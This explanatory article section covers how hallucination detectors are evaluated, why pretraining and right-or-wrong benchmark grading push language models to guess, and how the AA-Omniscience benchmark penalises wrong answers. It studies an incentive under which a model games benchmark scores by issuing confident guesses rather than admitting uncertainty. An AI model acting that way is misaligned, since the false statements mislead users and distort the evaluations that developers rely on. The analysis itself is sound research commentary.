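
The researchers ranked the estimators on each task and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model on different tasks, the correlation averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. For different models on the same task, it averaged 0.71 for long answers, 0.66 for short questions, 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for nonexistent things. An estimator's success under one definition is therefore a weak predictor of its success under another.

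All six families of estimators did better than chance on average on the short questions, but most were close to chance on RAGTruth. A model that gets a passage wrong may be quite confident in its answer, as with the misleading passages in *The Map of Misbelief*.

For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the number of tokens in a response predicted hallucination better than any estimator did. Responses with a hallucination were longer than those without in 75% of pairwise comparisons. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, since a longer response has more chances to contain an unsupported statement. Among responses of similar length, the token count predicted hallucination barely better than chance.

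The seven scores with the best averages over all tasks and models include the probability of the whole response, which needs no extra samples, and the token count, but not semantic entropy.

Estimators based on pointwise mutual information, the log-probability difference from the opening section, often ranked near the bottom. When the input is only a question, these estimators measure how much the answer depends on the question, and an invented birthday can depend on the question as much as the true one does.

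The three models are old and small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers chose them because RAGTruth's human labels apply only to responses those models had already written. Newer models might give a different ranking, but the low agreement between tasks is a good reason to test an estimator on the kind of error it is supposed to catch.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, ask why models guess at all. They first argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, leads to false statements even if that text contains none.

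Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Given a statement, the classifier calls it valid if the model's probability for it is above a threshold, and otherwise calls it an error. Half of the test statements come from the true training text and half are random errors. The proof then links the model's own error rate to the classifier's:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

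Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. The ratio is also small when a question has many possible wrong answers. When both terms are small, the model must often produce false statements if no classifier can tell them from true ones.

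No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday. For such facts, the paper derives a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of new birthday questions should be about people whose birthday never appeared there. A model that gives a date for one of these people will nearly always be wrong.

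The exact bound subtracts small corrections from the singleton rate:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 log N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples, the third term is 12 percentage points, which lowers the bound to about 8%.

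The result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not imitate its training text. After pretraining, developers can train a model to decline to answer, so Kalai and colleagues need a second argument to explain why guessing persists.

### How grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but may still score such a response below one that contains a hallucination.

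Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 points to the first model's 60 but makes 36 false statements. A developer who selects models by this score will choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty tied to a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right,

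expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

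(The paper gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A cost of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

If each wrong answer loses three points, the model that guesses falls from 64 points to −44, while the one that declines stays at 60. Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Unlike earlier penalties, the proposed ones use a threshold stated in the instructions, so a model can adjust to it. They also apply in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of in separate tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few separate tests cannot outweigh the many scores that reward guessing. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if its accuracy and error rate change appropriately as the threshold changes.

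### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues argue that search does not eliminate the problem. A model with access to documents has less need to guess, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Search also wouldn't help with counting the letters in a word.

Any threshold is arbitrary, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on who uses it and for what. The paper concedes this but argues that even a random threshold allows fair grading if the instructions state it. Without a stated threshold, models must trade accuracy against errors, and no imperfect model can be best for every user.

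The three grades (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") are also crude, because a slightly wrong date gets the same grade as a dangerously wrong dose, and no grade fits a useful partial answer such as "sometime in autumn". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly argues that checking only whether an answer is correct does not distinguish a confident mistake from one expressed with suitable doubt. Kalai and colleagues accept that their grades are incomplete, but defend them as an improvement on two grades that give no credit for declining to answer.

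The errors that Simhi and colleagues found are harder to fix with a penalty, which discourages only answers the model has reason to doubt. If a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer, under the rule it should still answer at every threshold in the table. Kalai and colleagues' example of letter counting points to a different remedy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts correctly by spelling out the word, so the improvement came from a better method rather than greater caution.

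The argument also shows only that guessing is the best way to get a high score, not how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Users may prefer an assistant that usually gives an answer, which would give developers a reason to discourage refusals regardless of how benchmarks score them.

### What AA-Omniscience counts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, applies a penalty of this kind. It tests models on 6,000 difficult questions without giving them documents or tools. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that declining is better than being wrong.

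Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The benchmark then reports three figures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

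index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues' scheme applies at a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would place it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate doesn't measure how often the model's answers are wrong. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

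| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |

Haiku and Fable 5 were wrong on about the same share of the questions, but Fable 5's hallucination rate was more than twice as high. Fable 5 knew four times as many answers, so its wrong answers made up a larger share of the much smaller number of questions it did not answer correctly. The last column is therefore also useful to a user who wants to know how often a model will mislead them. The hallucination rate is more useful for judging how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

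Telling a model to decline when unsure may have little effect. GPT-5 was given this instruction, yet its rate was 81% and it gave a wrong answer to nearly half of all the questions.

The figures for the two Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its shares of correct and wrong answers were each about 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's, so the two models had the same index. If the index deducted three points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about −4 and Fable 5 about −1, though both might have declined to answer more often if the prompt had stated the higher penalty.

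### Results in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first in both accuracy (79%) and the index, now called the net score (67). The difference between these figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57%.

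These scores may reflect answers from more than one model. The label for Fable 5.2 includes "Default Fallback", and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that 9% of the benchmark's questions were redirected from the earlier Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4% after rounding. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. On the older version, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. Even a model that knows very little can get a low rate by declining to answer most of the questions it doesn't know the answer to.

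The formula can even penalise learning. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to four in every 100 questions, all of which it had previously declined or answered only partially. It would still get 12 wrong, but the number it did not answer correctly would fall from 21 to 17, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 71%. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall Intelligence Index and the share of non-hallucinations 5%, so the four extra correct answers would lower the model's overall score by about 0.3 points.

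In AA-Omniscience, each model answers each question once. Jackson and colleagues found that the index barely changed when they repeated the test ten times with a sample of models, but individual answers can change on every run even when the total is stable. The published rates therefore combine arbitrary guesses, like the three birthdays, with false answers that a model would give every time. Grouping the answers from repeated runs by meaning would help separate the two.
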